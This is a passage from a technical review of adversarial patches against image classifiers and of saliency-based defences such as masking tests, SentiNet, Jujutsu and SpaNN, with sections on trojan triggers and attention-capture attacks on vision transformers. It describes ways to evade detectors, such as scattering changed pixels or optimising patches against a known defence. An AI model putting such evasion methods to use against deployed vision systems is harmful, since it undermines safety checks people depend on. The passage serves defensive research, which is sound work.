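Masking the 0.4% of pixels with the highest attribution changed the labels of 33% of clean pictures, and masking the top 0.1% still changed 18%. These changes are false alarms when the test is used as a detector, although Jha and colleagues describe natural pictures as robust to masking.

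Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures carry a successful patch and the test masks 0.4%:

- About 99 of the 100 patched pictures lose their label, which gives 99 true flags.
- About 33% of the 9,900 clean pictures lose theirs too, which gives about 3,270 false flags.
- A flagged picture therefore has about a 3% chance of carrying a patch.

A flag is three times as likely on a patched picture as on a clean one, so it triples the odds that a picture is patched. If half of all pictures carried patches, 75% of the flags would be correct, but where patches are rare, nearly all the flags are wrong. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels would reduce the false flags to about 1,780, which is 18 for every patched picture, even if the test caught every patch.

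A pass is more informative, because about 6,630 clean pictures would keep their label, along with perhaps one patched picture. The test could therefore be a first filter that clears two-thirds of the pictures and sends the rest to a slower check. This works only if attackers have not designed their patches to pass the test.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) uses a similar masking loop for robot models that turn camera pictures and instructions into movements, but it first checks whether there is an attack. The defence compares what the camera shows with the position measured by the robot's internal sensors. If the two disagree by more than a threshold, it masks tiles of the picture in order of attribution until they agree again or it reaches a fixed limit.

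The researchers found high attributions on both the patch and the robot, since both can affect the comparison. They excluded the area where they expected the robot to be. A defence for an ordinary photograph has no information about where the real object should be, so high attribution alone is not enough to determine what to remove.

### How much of a patch the mask removes

Inception-v3 takes 299-by-299-pixel images as input, so 0.4% of an image is about 358 pixels. If the percentage is taken only of pixels with positive attributions, as on MNIST, the mask is smaller. The baseball patch has 2,500 pixels, so a mask that fell entirely on the patch would remove at most about 14% of it.

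The size of the banana and toaster patches is less clear, because "25%" could refer to area or to width. Brown, Mané and colleagues, in *Code from Adversarial Patch*, use both measures. Their program sets the patch size with a "scale", which is the diameter of a round patch as a fraction of the picture's width. Their graphs instead show the patch's share of the area, $a$, which the program converts with

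$$\text{scale} = 2\sqrt{a/\pi}$$

A patch covering 25% of the image's area would contain about 22,350 pixels, and the mask would remove at most 1.6% of them. A patch with a scale of 0.25 would cover only 4.9% of the image, or about 4,390 pixels, and the mask would remove at most 8% of them.

The 25% could refer to the patch's area or its width, and there is evidence for both. The sizes that Jha and colleagues tested (25%, 30%, 35% and 40%) suggest area, because all four are among the areas that Brown and colleagues plot. But the patches succeeded on only about 35% to 38% of the pictures, which is low for a patch covering a quarter of the area, given that Karmon and colleagues read the original curves as showing about 90% success at 10% of the area. The low success rate fits a width of 25% better, though a poorly optimised patch could also explain it. Raj's dissertation repeats "25%" without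 defining it.

A larger discrepancy concerns the size of the mask. In the conference poster *Self-Improving Cyber-Physical System*, Jha (2019) plots the masking curves on an axis from 0 to 40%, while the paper's axis runs from 0 to 0.4%. The poster's caption still gives 0.4%, and its labels for the yawl example change the paper's 4% to 0.4%. If 40% were correct, the mask would contain about 35,760 pixels, enough to erase any of these patches completely, and a 99% detection rate would be unsurprising. The 0.4% figure is better supported because the paper gives it repeatedly in its text and captions, but only repeating the experiment could settle the question.

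In the patch-size test, Jha and colleagues report that smaller patches were easier to detect. They write in the caption that masking 0.4% of the pixels changed "nearly 80%" of labels for pictures with adversarial patches. This is consistent with the figures of 98% and above for the banana and toaster patches at 25% only if it describes the larger sizes or an average that includes them. If it describes the larger sizes, an attacker could escape detection on about one picture in five by using a bigger patch, though the patch would be more conspicuous.

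Jha and colleagues explain the difference by saying that smaller patches have more concentrated attributions. But the mask stays about the same size while the patch grows, so it removes a smaller share of a larger patch. This could produce the same trend even if the attributions were spread evenly inside every patch.

### Does concentration explain the result?

Masking a few hundred pixels changed the label on almost every patched picture. If the percentages are right, this is good evidence that the false labels depended on a small number of pixels. It is weaker evidence that the attributions concentrated on the patch. Jha and colleagues support that claim with example pictures and the statement that most high-attribution pixels lay in the patch, but they do not report what share of the masked pixels, or of the total attribution, fell there.

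They also report no random-masking control. Blacking out 358 randomly chosen pixels inside each patch would show whether the ranking matters. If the label changed nearly as often, the patches would simply be fragile, and the attributions would have added little beyond locating them. Masking the highest-ranked pixels outside the patch would test whether black specks disrupt the classifier wherever they fall. This second control is especially important because 33% of the clean pictures lost their label.

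*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, a second 2019 paper by Jha, Raj and colleagues, shows that a small fraction of the pixel values has most of the high attributions on ImageNet pictures generally. Concentration in a few pixels therefore does not by itself distinguish patched pictures from clean ones. A patch may be unusual because these values lie together in one region and support a label that nothing else in the picture supports. The masking test does not directly measure either property.

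Some patches attract little attribution. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested decals that hide vehicles from networks that label each pixel of an aerial photograph. Between 0% and 6% of the Grad-CAM total for the vehicle class fell inside the decal. These decals remove evidence for the vehicle, whereas the banana, toaster and baseball patches add evidence for a target class, so the masking results may apply only to patches that add evidence.

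Jha and colleagues conclude that current attacks cannot fool both the classifier and the masking test, but they did not run an adaptive attack, meaning one optimised with knowledge of the defence. They acknowledge that the test is not foolproof and that other researchers had already shown how to manipulate attributions.

An attacker could start with an option in Brown and colleagues' code, off by default, that randomly drops values from the patch during optimisation. A patch optimised this way would have to work with parts missing, which is close to what the masking test requires.

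### Attribution-based confidence

The masking test gives a yes-or-no result for a chosen fraction of masked pixels. In their second paper, Jha and colleagues replaced it with attribution-based confidence, a score between 0 and 1. It measures how often the label stays the same under random changes to the pixels with the highest attribution. They used this score instead of the classifier's softmax confidence, which is a poor warning sign, as the toaster sticker showed.

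The computation begins with an attribution $A_j$ for each pixel value $x_j$, using a black baseline. It then gives each value a probability of being changed:

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

The algorithm makes altered pictures by setting values to black with these probabilities, and runs the classifier on each. The confidence is the share of altered pictures that keep the original label, so it is 0.3 if 30 of 100 keep it. Unlike the masking test, this method uses the size of an attribution but not its sign, and two runs on the same picture can give slightly different results.

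The written algorithm does not specify how many values to change in each altered picture. The probabilities add up to 1, so applying them once to each value would change only one value per picture on average, which would rarely be enough to overcome a strong patch. In the paper's yawl example, however, the masks cover 0.2% and 4% of the attributions, and many of the altered pictures go from "banana" back to "yawl". The experiments therefore probably changed many values at once.

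Jha and colleagues justify dividing by $x_j$ with a theorem that $A_j/x_j$ approximates how sensitive the output is to $x_j$ near the picture. With a black baseline, $A_j$ is $x_j$ times the average gradient along the path. Its derivative with respect to $x_j$ has two parts, the average gradient and a term for how that average changes with $x_j$. In the proof, they drop the second part, which leaves the average gradient, $A_j/x_j$.

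That omission matters in the one-input example from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the function rises to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the attribution is 1, so the theorem gives a sensitivity of 1/2. The true sensitivity is 0, and the dropped term of −1/2 accounts for the difference.

One NeurIPS reviewer of *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found the theorem suspicious for this reason, but thought the method made sense without it. It can still be sensible to change pixels with a high average gradient, as long as nobody treats the average as the local sensitivity.

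The patch experiment again used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with the same three patch types and sizes. Jha and colleagues report that confidence was low for most of the attacked pictures, but they give the results only as curves, without a detection rate or false alarm rate for a particular threshold. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text whether the score improves on the masking test's 33%.

For a network trained on MNIST digits, the reported confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, 26% of pictures of letters and 19% of pictures of clothing. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore reject 30% of the ordinary digits and still accept about a fifth to a quarter of the pictures of letters and clothing. DeepSHAP, another attribution method, did slightly better than Integrated Gradients on those pictures, and plain gradients did worst.

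The reviewers raised other doubts about the method:

- Integrated Gradients maps of ImageNet pictures did not look sparse to one of them, which would weaken the reason for sampling by attribution.
- With a black baseline, the method may never test evidence that depends on black pixels.
- Platt scaling, which adjusts a classifier's confidence using a separate set of labelled examples, also gave unfamiliar pictures lower confidence. Developers usually have such a set, so avoiding the need for one may be only a small advantage.

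*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that an autonomous system is safe, adds that developers would need to justify the accuracy of the attributions before relying on the score. It also says a system will probably need a separate monitor for its environment.

One reviewer also warned that an attacker who takes the Integrated Gradients map into account could give an adversarial picture a high confidence score. Jha and colleagues accept that attacks on the score are possible. They argue that fooling both the classifier and the score is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but they did not test how much harder.

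## Why attributions gather on a patch, and when they do not

Masking a few hundred high-attribution pixels changed the label on nearly every picture with a banana, toaster or baseball patch, but this does not explain why attributions would gather on a patch. Researchers have offered competing explanations, partly because they measured different things.

### The salience hypothesis

*Adversarial Patch* explains the attack by how pictures in classification datasets are labelled. A training photograph may show a table, a notebook and a banana, but it has only one correct label. Brown and colleagues argue that a network trained on such pictures must learn to find and report the most salient item, the one that stands out most. Optimising the patch makes it "much more salient" than any real object, so the network reports the patch for the same reason it would normally report the banana.

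The hypothesis that patches work because they are salient would explain why heatmaps highlight them, but the paper includes no heatmaps or other measurements of salience. It shows that patches decide the classifier's label, and do so more effectively than a photograph of a real toaster. If "salient" only means "likely to decide the label", the hypothesis restates that result.

An object detector labels every object in a picture rather than choosing one. Based on the hypothesis, Brown and colleagues therefore expected a toaster patch to make a detector report a toaster where the patch is, without changing what it reports elsewhere.

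### What LaVAN's gradients measured

Karmon and colleagues tested the salience claim by measuring how a patched picture would have to change to lose its false label. They took gradient steps over the whole picture, including the patch, towards the original class until the network predicted that class again, then summed the absolute size of the steps at each pixel. The result resembles the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues but accumulates several gradients. In a second version, they moved the picture away from the target class instead.

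In a picture of a killer whale that the network labelled "baseball", many of the changes fell inside the patch, but many others accentuated the whale's body. In a picture of a sports car labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, both versions barely changed the patch, and the steps towards "sports car" mostly strengthened the front of the car and its surroundings.

To measure this more widely, the researchers pasted 28 universal patches, half with valid pixel values and half with unrestricted ones, into the bottom right corner of 100 test pictures. For each picture, they found the most active 42×42 window in the map, ranking windows first by their largest single value and then by their total, and checked whether it overlapped the patch.

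| Patches | Direction of the steps | Overlap, ranked by largest value | Overlap, ranked by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted values | Towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted values | Away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixel values | Towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixel values | Away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window placed at random in a 299×299 picture would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. Six of the eight figures are below 2.7%, and the other two are about twice that. Karmon and colleagues conclude that the network often fails to identify the patch as the source of the error, which contradicts the salience hypothesis.

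Placing the patch in a corner may have lowered these figures. Gu and colleagues later found that patches fool a ResNet more often near the centre of the picture than in the corners, even when the main object is in a corner. They suggest that central pixels affect more of the network's neurons. If so, gradients in the corner would tend to be weak whatever the corner contained. The test also appears to include every picture, even the 21% or so on which the patches with valid pixel values had failed to change the original label.

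More basically, the maps show where further changes would undo the label, which may not be where the evidence for it came from. A network can return to "sports car" because the car has become more prominent, even if the patch supplied all the evidence for "iPod". Testing for movement away from the target class is more direct, but it still measures the effect of a further change. Jha and colleagues used Integrated Gradients instead and report that most of the high attributions fell on the patch, including for LaVAN's baseball patch. Their finding is compatible with the earlier one, even for the same patch.

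### Average pooling in convolutional networks

For a 224×224 picture, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7×7 grid of cells, each holding the values of all the feature maps at one position. The network averages the 49 cells and computes the class scores from that average. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, point out that scoring each cell separately and then averaging the scores would give the same result. Leaving out a constant, the score of class $c$ is

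$$S_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} s_c(i,j)$$

where $s_c(i,j)$ is the evidence for that class in cell $(i,j)$. Every cell has the same weight, but the ReLU operation sets no upper limit on feature values, so there is no fixed limit on how much evidence a cell can supply.

In an invented example, a toaster patch fills four cells and supplies 30 units of evidence for "toaster" in each. The other 45 cells supply 0.8 units each, from stray edges and textures.

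- The patch supplies 4 × 30 = 120 units.
- The rest of the picture supplies 45 × 0.8 = 36 units.
- The total is 156 units, so the toaster score is 156/49, or about 3.2.
- The patch supplies 120/156 of the evidence, or 77%, from 8% of the cells.

Suppose a banana fills 12 of the other cells and supplies 10 units for "banana" in each. The banana score is then 120/49, or about 2.4, and the classifier reports "toaster" even though the evidence for the banana is intact. If no cell could supply more than 10 units, the toaster score would be only about 1.6 and the label would stay "banana".

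On a network that ends this way, Grad-CAM shows exactly these contributions, with any negative ones set to zero, so 77% of the heatmap's total would lie on the patch. Subramanya and colleagues measured an energy ratio of about 76% for ordinary patches, but the close match is a coincidence because the example's numbers are arbitrary. For some target classes, the heatmaps barely highlight ordinary patches.

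A gradient map of the same example would instead be flat across all 49 cells, because adding one unit of evidence to any cell raises the toaster score by 1/49, whether the cell already supplies 30 units or 0.8. Real maps are not flat, because gradients with respect to pixels also pass through the earlier layers. Still, the example shows how a patch can supply most of a score without standing out in a gradient map, which may explain much of the disagreement between Karmon and colleagues and Jha and colleagues.

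Xiang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels, and it misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Some cells held extremely large values of this kind as evidence for the wrong class. *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (2021) reports that universal patches usually produce feature vectors with very large norms, or overall sizes, in popular convolutional networks. Its proposed defence limits those norms, much like the 10-unit cap in the example.

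The example unrealistically assumes that a patch affects only the cells it covers. Each cell in a ResNet-50's final grid has a receptive field of 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the picture. A patch can therefore influence most of the cells, though its influence falls off steeply with distance from the centre of each field. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the share of ImageNet cells that favoured a wrong class rose from 59.9% on clean pictures to 84.4% on attacked ones. This is about 12 more cells out of 49, although the patch had the area of only one or two. On ImageNette, a subset with ten classes, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%.

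A heatmap can therefore be bright well outside a patch and still be correct, because the patch may have produced the evidence in those cells. The pooling account also does not fit every convolutional network. VGG16, which labelled the tabletop photograph "toaster", uses separate weights for each position instead of averaging the cells, although its feature values also have no upper limit.

Pooling supports part of the salience hypothesis, because the patch does outweigh the object. But large feature values and simple averaging are enough to explain this, so the network need not have learned to search for the most prominent item.

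### Attention capture in vision transformers

A vision transformer stores each tile's values in a token. Many also have a class token, which gathers evidence for the label. To decide how much of each token to mix into the others, every layer computes a query and a key from each token and multiplies them together to get $Z_{ij}$, the similarity between token $i$'s query and token $j$'s key. Softmax turns the similarities into attention weights:

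$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{Z_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{Z_{ik}}}$$

In average pooling, a patch can change what its cells contain but not the weight of each cell, which is 1/49. In a transformer, a patch can also change how much attention weight its tiles get. Each query's weights add up to 1, so any weight the patch gains comes from the other tokens. With 196 tiles and a class token, a tile gets about 0.5% of the weight if all similarities are equal, half if its similarity is 5.3 higher than the rest, and 99% if it is 10 higher.

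Gu and colleagues compared ResNets with DeiT models, a family of vision transformers. They paired models of similar size and trained both in the same way, because training techniques alone can change how vulnerable a network is. Each patch covered one tile and could produce any wrong label. The table also gives results from their gradient maps for the wrong label.

| Network | Pictures misclassified, 16×16 patch | Gradient inside 16×16 patch | Gradient inside 32×32 patch | Largest gradient is inside 16×16 patch |
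|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 0.55% | 2.08% | 0.25% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 2.21% | 6.31% | 9.63% |
| ResNet-18 | 39.4% | 0.38% | 1.31% | 0.05% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 1.33% | 4.97% | 6.49% |

A 16×16 patch covers 0.51% of a 224×224 picture and a 32×32 patch covers 2.04%, so on ResNet-50 each patch contained about as much of the gradient as it would if the gradient were spread evenly. This agrees with the LaVAN results. On DeiT-small, the patches contained three to four times as much, but almost 98% of the gradient still lay outside the smaller patch, and Gu and colleagues say the main attention stayed on the object.

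They also used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from successive layers, and again found that patches attracted attention. Attention weights show how much information the network takes from a tile, but unlike attributions, they don't show whether that information raises the score of a particular class.

Several comparisons suggest that the attention mechanism makes transformers vulnerable. Mixer, a network that divides pictures into tiles but has no attention, misclassified 31% of patched pictures, about the same as a ResNet. Swin Transformers, whose attention covers only small groups of tiles at a time, were as robust as convolutional networks in this test. Patches moved by one tile along a row or column still fooled DeiT-tiny on 28% to 29% of pictures, but patches moved by one pixel did so on only about 2%. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions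 that need not line up with a tile, they fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of pictures, so alignment helps the attacker but isn't essential.

They then changed the attention directly, by dividing every similarity by a temperature greater than 1 before applying softmax. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would reduce the patch's weight from 99% to 43%. The change made the transformers more robust, as expected if the patches work partly by attracting attention, and it rarely reduced their accuracy on clean pictures.

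*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains how one tile can attract nearly every query. In trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If a patch moves its own key towards the queries, that key can become the best match for most of them at once.

Ordinary attacks make little use of this. The gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the value vectors they multiply, so the optimisation mostly changes the value vectors. Lovisotto and colleagues' Attention-Fool attacks add an objective that directly raises the similarity between the patch's key and the queries before softmax.

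They tested 16×16 patches in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. ViT-B classified 85.0% of the clean pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.1% with patches from their strongest standard attack, and to 0.1% when they added the attention objective. On a version that takes 384×384 pictures, where the patch covers 0.17% of the area, adding the objective reduced accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9%. On DeiT-B it reduced accuracy only from 16.8% to 13.1%, and one variant of the objective made the attack weaker. Attracting more attention therefore strengthens the attack on some transformers, but the standard attack alone caused most of the drop in accuracy.

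*Patch-Fool* (2022) also attacks attention through a single tile. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, small gradients hinder the attack because its objective uses the attention weights after softmax. In their comparison, with the patch in a fixed position, Patch-Fool reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 17.5%.

They also attacked DETR, an object detector that passes convolutional features through a transformer. A 64×64 patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, reduced one version's mean average precision, a standard score out of 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects, from 54.4 to 2.1. The researchers excluded boxes that lay mostly inside the patch, so the score fell because the detector missed objects elsewhere in the picture. Optimising the patch only for attention in the first transformer layer, and not for the detector's output, gave the same score.

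The DETR experiment shows that a detector can be vulnerable across the whole picture even though it labels every object separately. Brown and colleagues had instead expected a patch to leave the rest of the picture unaffected. The experiment doesn't directly test their toaster patch, because Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their patches to make the detector miss objects.

### Two meanings of a distorted map

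Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared a ResNet's heatmaps before and after two kinds of attack. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 pictures in ten classes. When an attack changed a few pixels strongly, saliency moved either towards those pixels or away from them. When a PGD attack changed every pixel slightly, saliency spread out around the object. Kotyan and Vargas call both results distortions, but they show only example maps and do not measure how often each pattern occurred.

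A "distorted" map can mean one that differs from the map for the clean picture, or one that is unfaithful, meaning it does not show what caused the classifier's output. When the toaster sticker beside a banana produces the label "toaster", a map for "toaster" that highlights the sticker is distorted only in the first sense, because the sticker did cause the wrong label. A score based on how well a map matches the main object would therefore penalise this map even though it is correct.

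A correct map need not highlight the changed pixels. An attack can weaken the evidence for the original label until another class scores higher on evidence that was already in the image. The map for the new label could then correctly highlight an unchanged area. In some of the Grad-CAM examples from Kotyan and Vargas, one class's map shifted away from a changed pixel while another's concentrated on it, so the maps for both labels together give more information than either alone.

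### Testing heatmaps on trojan triggers

Researchers can test heatmaps more directly by giving a network a fault whose cause they already know. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with trojans, which are faults trained into a network so that a particular feature, called the trigger, produces a chosen label. Unlike an adversarial patch, which exploits a network as it is, a trojan changes the network's weights. The trigger can be an ordinary picture and need not be hidden from heatmaps.

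Casper and colleagues used four patch triggers: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. They pasted each one at 64×64 pixels into 1 in every 3,000 training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. They also varied the patch's colours, added noise and blurred its edges, so that the network could not just learn to recognise a sharp border. The triggers worked on 92% to 98% of the validation pictures they were meant for. For example, the emoji made the network report "bullfrog" for any kind of picture, while the strawberry made it report "goose" for pictures of red wolves.

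The researchers then ran 16 attribution methods from a standard software library on 100 pictures containing patch triggers, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. For each picture, they made a ground-truth map with a value of 1 at every pixel of the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and calculated its correlation with each attribution map. They did the same for the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. An attribution method whose correlation is no higher than the edge detector's has provided little useful information about where the trigger is.

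Only occlusion maps consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradient saliency and four other methods beat it on average, but by modest margins. Casper and colleagues do not list Integrated Gradients or Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant of Grad-CAM, among the methods that did better. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers supplied pictures that already contained the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trojan might not have.

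The correlation score favours some kinds of map over others. If a map highlights a tenth of the trigger's pixels equally and nothing else, every highlighted pixel is correct, but the correlation is only about 0.30 because the map leaves the rest of the trigger blank. A mix of positive and negative attributions inside the trigger would also reduce the score. An occlusion map made with a large square has an advantage because it tends to fill a region more evenly.

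The masking test can succeed even if the map misses most of the patch, because it needs only a few important pixels. The benchmark tests whether the map locates the whole trigger, which matters more to someone who wants to find and remove it. This difference helps reconcile the poor score for Integrated Gradients with the masking results.

Casper and colleagues add that occlusion can work poorly for very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. They also warn that trojans create unusually strong links between a trigger and a label, so a trojan may be easier to find than an ordinary fault.

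*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) extends this approach to less obvious triggers, including fixed patterns blended into pictures at different strengths and invisible triggers that differ from picture to picture. It also selects the elements with the highest attributions, up to a chosen percentage, so that a map can be compared with the trigger even if it doesn't highlight the whole trigger evenly.

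Attributions have been better at identifying trojaned networks than at outlining triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting trojans, says that attribution maps often show abnormal importance around triggers. In a round of tests on networks that detect malicious PDF files, attribution-based detection reached an ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. At that level, a randomly chosen trojaned network would get a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one about 99% of the time. PDF files are very different from photographs, and the detector had to decide only whether a network contained a trojan. An unusual pattern of attributions could be enough for that, even if it did not show exactly where the trigger was.

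## Using saliency maps to find and remove patches

Unlike the masking test, a defence that restores the correct label has to find most of the patch and remove it. Defences that use saliency maps for this follow some or all of the same steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for the label that the classifier reported.
2. Select a compact region where the map is bright.
3. Check whether that region controls the label.
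4. Black out the region or paint over it, and classify the picture again.

Step 3 matters most for avoiding false alarms, because a clean picture also has a bright region, usually on the object itself.

### Blacking out the brightest region

Hayes's *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (2018) treats a patch like a watermark on a photograph. The defence computes a saliency map with guided backpropagation, which sends a gradient back through the network and sets it to zero at any ReLU where either the gradient or the original input was negative. It keeps the map's pixels above a brightness threshold, fills small gaps between them and discards connected regions below a minimum area. It then blacks out the remaining regions of the image without checking whether they control the label.

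Hayes also tested an easier version, in which the defender knows where the patch is and fills the area using the surrounding pixels. The table gives results for toaster patches on VGG-19, from tests on 400 ImageNet pictures.

| Share of picture covered | Attack success rate without defence | Labels restored when the defence must find the patch | Labels restored when the location is known |
|---|---|---|---|
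| 2% | 55.1% | 95.9% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 68.4% | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 53.8% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 100% | 9.0% | 66.2% |

The full defence worked well on small patches and almost never on the largest ones. Trouble finding the patch may not fully explain the gap between the last two columns, because the full defence leaves the removed area black, while the version that is given the patch's location fills it in. The full defence usually took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per picture, compared with less than 0.05 seconds when the location was known.

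Weaker attacks were harder to undo. When Hayes optimised LaVAN patches covering 2% of the picture until the target class reached 90% confidence, the defence restored 98% of the labels. When he stopped optimising as soon as the label was wrong, it restored only 63%. He attributes the drop to the weaker gradient signal.

The defence also lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean pictures, from 74.2% to 65.4%. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) found a larger drop, from 75.6% to 52.8%, when they tested the defence with Inception-v3 on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. On pictures with 42×42 LaVAN patches, it raised accuracy from 11.0% to 67.7%, so the network did better on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Naseer and colleagues point out that on a clean picture the map highlights the object, so the defence removes the object instead of a patch.

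Their own method, local gradients smoothing, does not use the classifier to look for patches. It relies on image gradients, which measure how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, rather than on the gradient of a class score. The method divides the picture into overlapping 15×15 blocks and selects those with a high average gradient. It then darkens the pixels in these blocks:

$$x' = x \odot (1 - \lambda g)$$

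Here $g$ is the image gradient scaled to between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the darkening. At the strongest setting, Inception-v3 classified 71.1% of clean pictures and 70.9% of the LaVAN pictures correctly. The method depends on patches having sharp, fine detail, so it could miss a smooth patch.

Hayes also got around his own defence by scattering the changed pixels, still 2% of the picture, so that they no longer formed a dense cluster. The defence restored only 29.9% of the labels when he scattered them over a quarter of the picture, and 4.6% when he scattered them over all of it. An attacker can scatter changes this way in a file uploaded to an online classifier, but not with a single compact sticker.

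### Testing the region on other pictures

Unlike most real objects, a universal patch produces the same label in almost any picture. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses this to distinguish a patch from an ordinary bright region. It needs the picture, the classifier's weights and a set of clean test pictures.

SentiNet begins with a Grad-CAM map for the reported label and keeps every area with at least 15% of the map's maximum brightness. The areas it keeps can include both the patch and a real object. To separate them, SentiNet divides the image into segments, classifies each one and takes the two most confident labels other than the reported one. It makes a Grad-CAM map for each of these labels and subtracts the overlap from the first map. In one example from a face-recognition network, the first map covered both a trojan trigger and the person's face, and the subtraction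 removed the face.

The detector then pastes each candidate region onto the clean pictures and takes two measurements:

- how many of the pictures now receive the suspicious label
- how confident the classifier remains when random noise fills the same area instead.

The noise controls for occlusion. A large piece of an ordinary photograph can change many labels by covering the objects underneath, but noise of the same size would disrupt the classifier too. An adversarial patch changes many labels, while noise in its place has little effect. Chou and colleagues fit a classifier to these two measurements on clean pictures and flag any picture that falls outside the normal range.

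SentiNet detected 96.2% of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 4.6%. These averages combine adversarial patches with trojans and poisoned training data, so the rates for patches alone may differ. If the averages did apply to patches, and 100 of 10,000 pictures carried one, SentiNet would correctly flag about 96 pictures and wrongly flag about 459. About 17% of its flags would be correct, compared with 3% for the masking test under the same assumption.

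This accuracy requires a lot of computation. Each candidate region requires two runs of the network per test picture, so three regions and 100 test pictures would require 600 runs, in addition to the runs for the segments.

Chou and colleagues also tried seven adaptive attacks on parts of SentiNet. They report that a patch could escape detection only if its saliency was so low that it usually failed on random pictures. This is good evidence about universal patches, but an attacker who optimises a new patch for every picture needs each patch to work only on that picture.

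Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2021), in *Jujutsu*, also move the suspicious region to another picture, but they add a repair step. To find the region, they use SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x S_c(x + \eta_i)$$

Here $S_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$ and each $\eta_i$ is random noise. The brightest pixel in this map can still lie on a real object, so Chen and colleagues replace each value with the average of its neighbourhood before drawing a box around the maximum. With a 5×5 neighbourhood, a pixel of value 10 surrounded by zeros falls to 0.4, while a pixel inside a large area of value 4 stays at 4. Averaging therefore favours patches, whose high values tend to be close together.

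Jujutsu then copies the contents of the box into a clean picture that the attacker has not seen. It places them where that picture's saliency is lowest, to avoid covering the main object. If the classifier gives both pictures the same label, Jujutsu flags the original as attacked. In one example, the original was clean, but a piece of it was placed at random and hid the object in the second picture. The labels matched, causing a false alarm. Placing the piece in the least salient area avoided the false alarm.

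For a flagged picture, Jujutsu masks some or all of the box and repaints the masked area using a generative adversarial network, which can produce realistic images. In a picture that the classifier had labelled "toaster", masking alone changed the label to "monitor", and repainting then changed it to the correct label, "drumstick". Removing the attacker's label is therefore easier than restoring the right one. Chen and colleagues also found that repainting only part of the patch often removed the target label, which agrees with the masking test.

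Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu on eight networks and four datasets, and they claim it detects patches accurately with few false alarms. Dutta and Zhang separately tested it on ordinary patches, and none of those made with Brown and colleagues' method still produced the target label after Jujutsu was applied. Their test counts only attacks, so it does not measure false alarms.

Jujutsu should need fewer runs than SentiNet because it compares labels on a transplanted picture instead of counting successes over a large set. Most of its computation comes from the $n$ gradients and the network that repaints the picture. It draws one box, so it assumes the attacker used one patch.

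### Detecting several patches

In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) designed a detector that works for an unknown number of patches. It sums the feature maps of the network's first convolutional layer into a single map $M$. They call the values in $M$ saliency, but these are activations rather than attributions for a class.

A detector that uses one brightness threshold can miss a patch if the threshold is badly chosen, and an attacker can design a patch to stay below it. SpaNN uses 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95% of the map's maximum. At each threshold $\beta$, it makes a black-and-white map:

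$$B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_{ij} \ge \beta \max(M) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring white cells. For each threshold, SpaNN records the number of white cells, the number of clusters and two measures of distance within clusters. The resulting 80 numbers show how the bright areas shrink and break up as the threshold rises. A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked pictures, turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

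Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained this network on pictures with one patch and tested it on pictures with one, two or four. Each patch was 32×32 pixels. The table shows how often three detectors distinguished clean ImageNet pictures from pictures whose patches had changed the classifier's label.

| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
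| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |

Themis looks for areas of dense activity at a fixed threshold and checks whether covering one changes the label. If two patches support the wrong label, covering one may leave the label unchanged, which would explain the sharp drop. Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, where pixel values are unusually varied.

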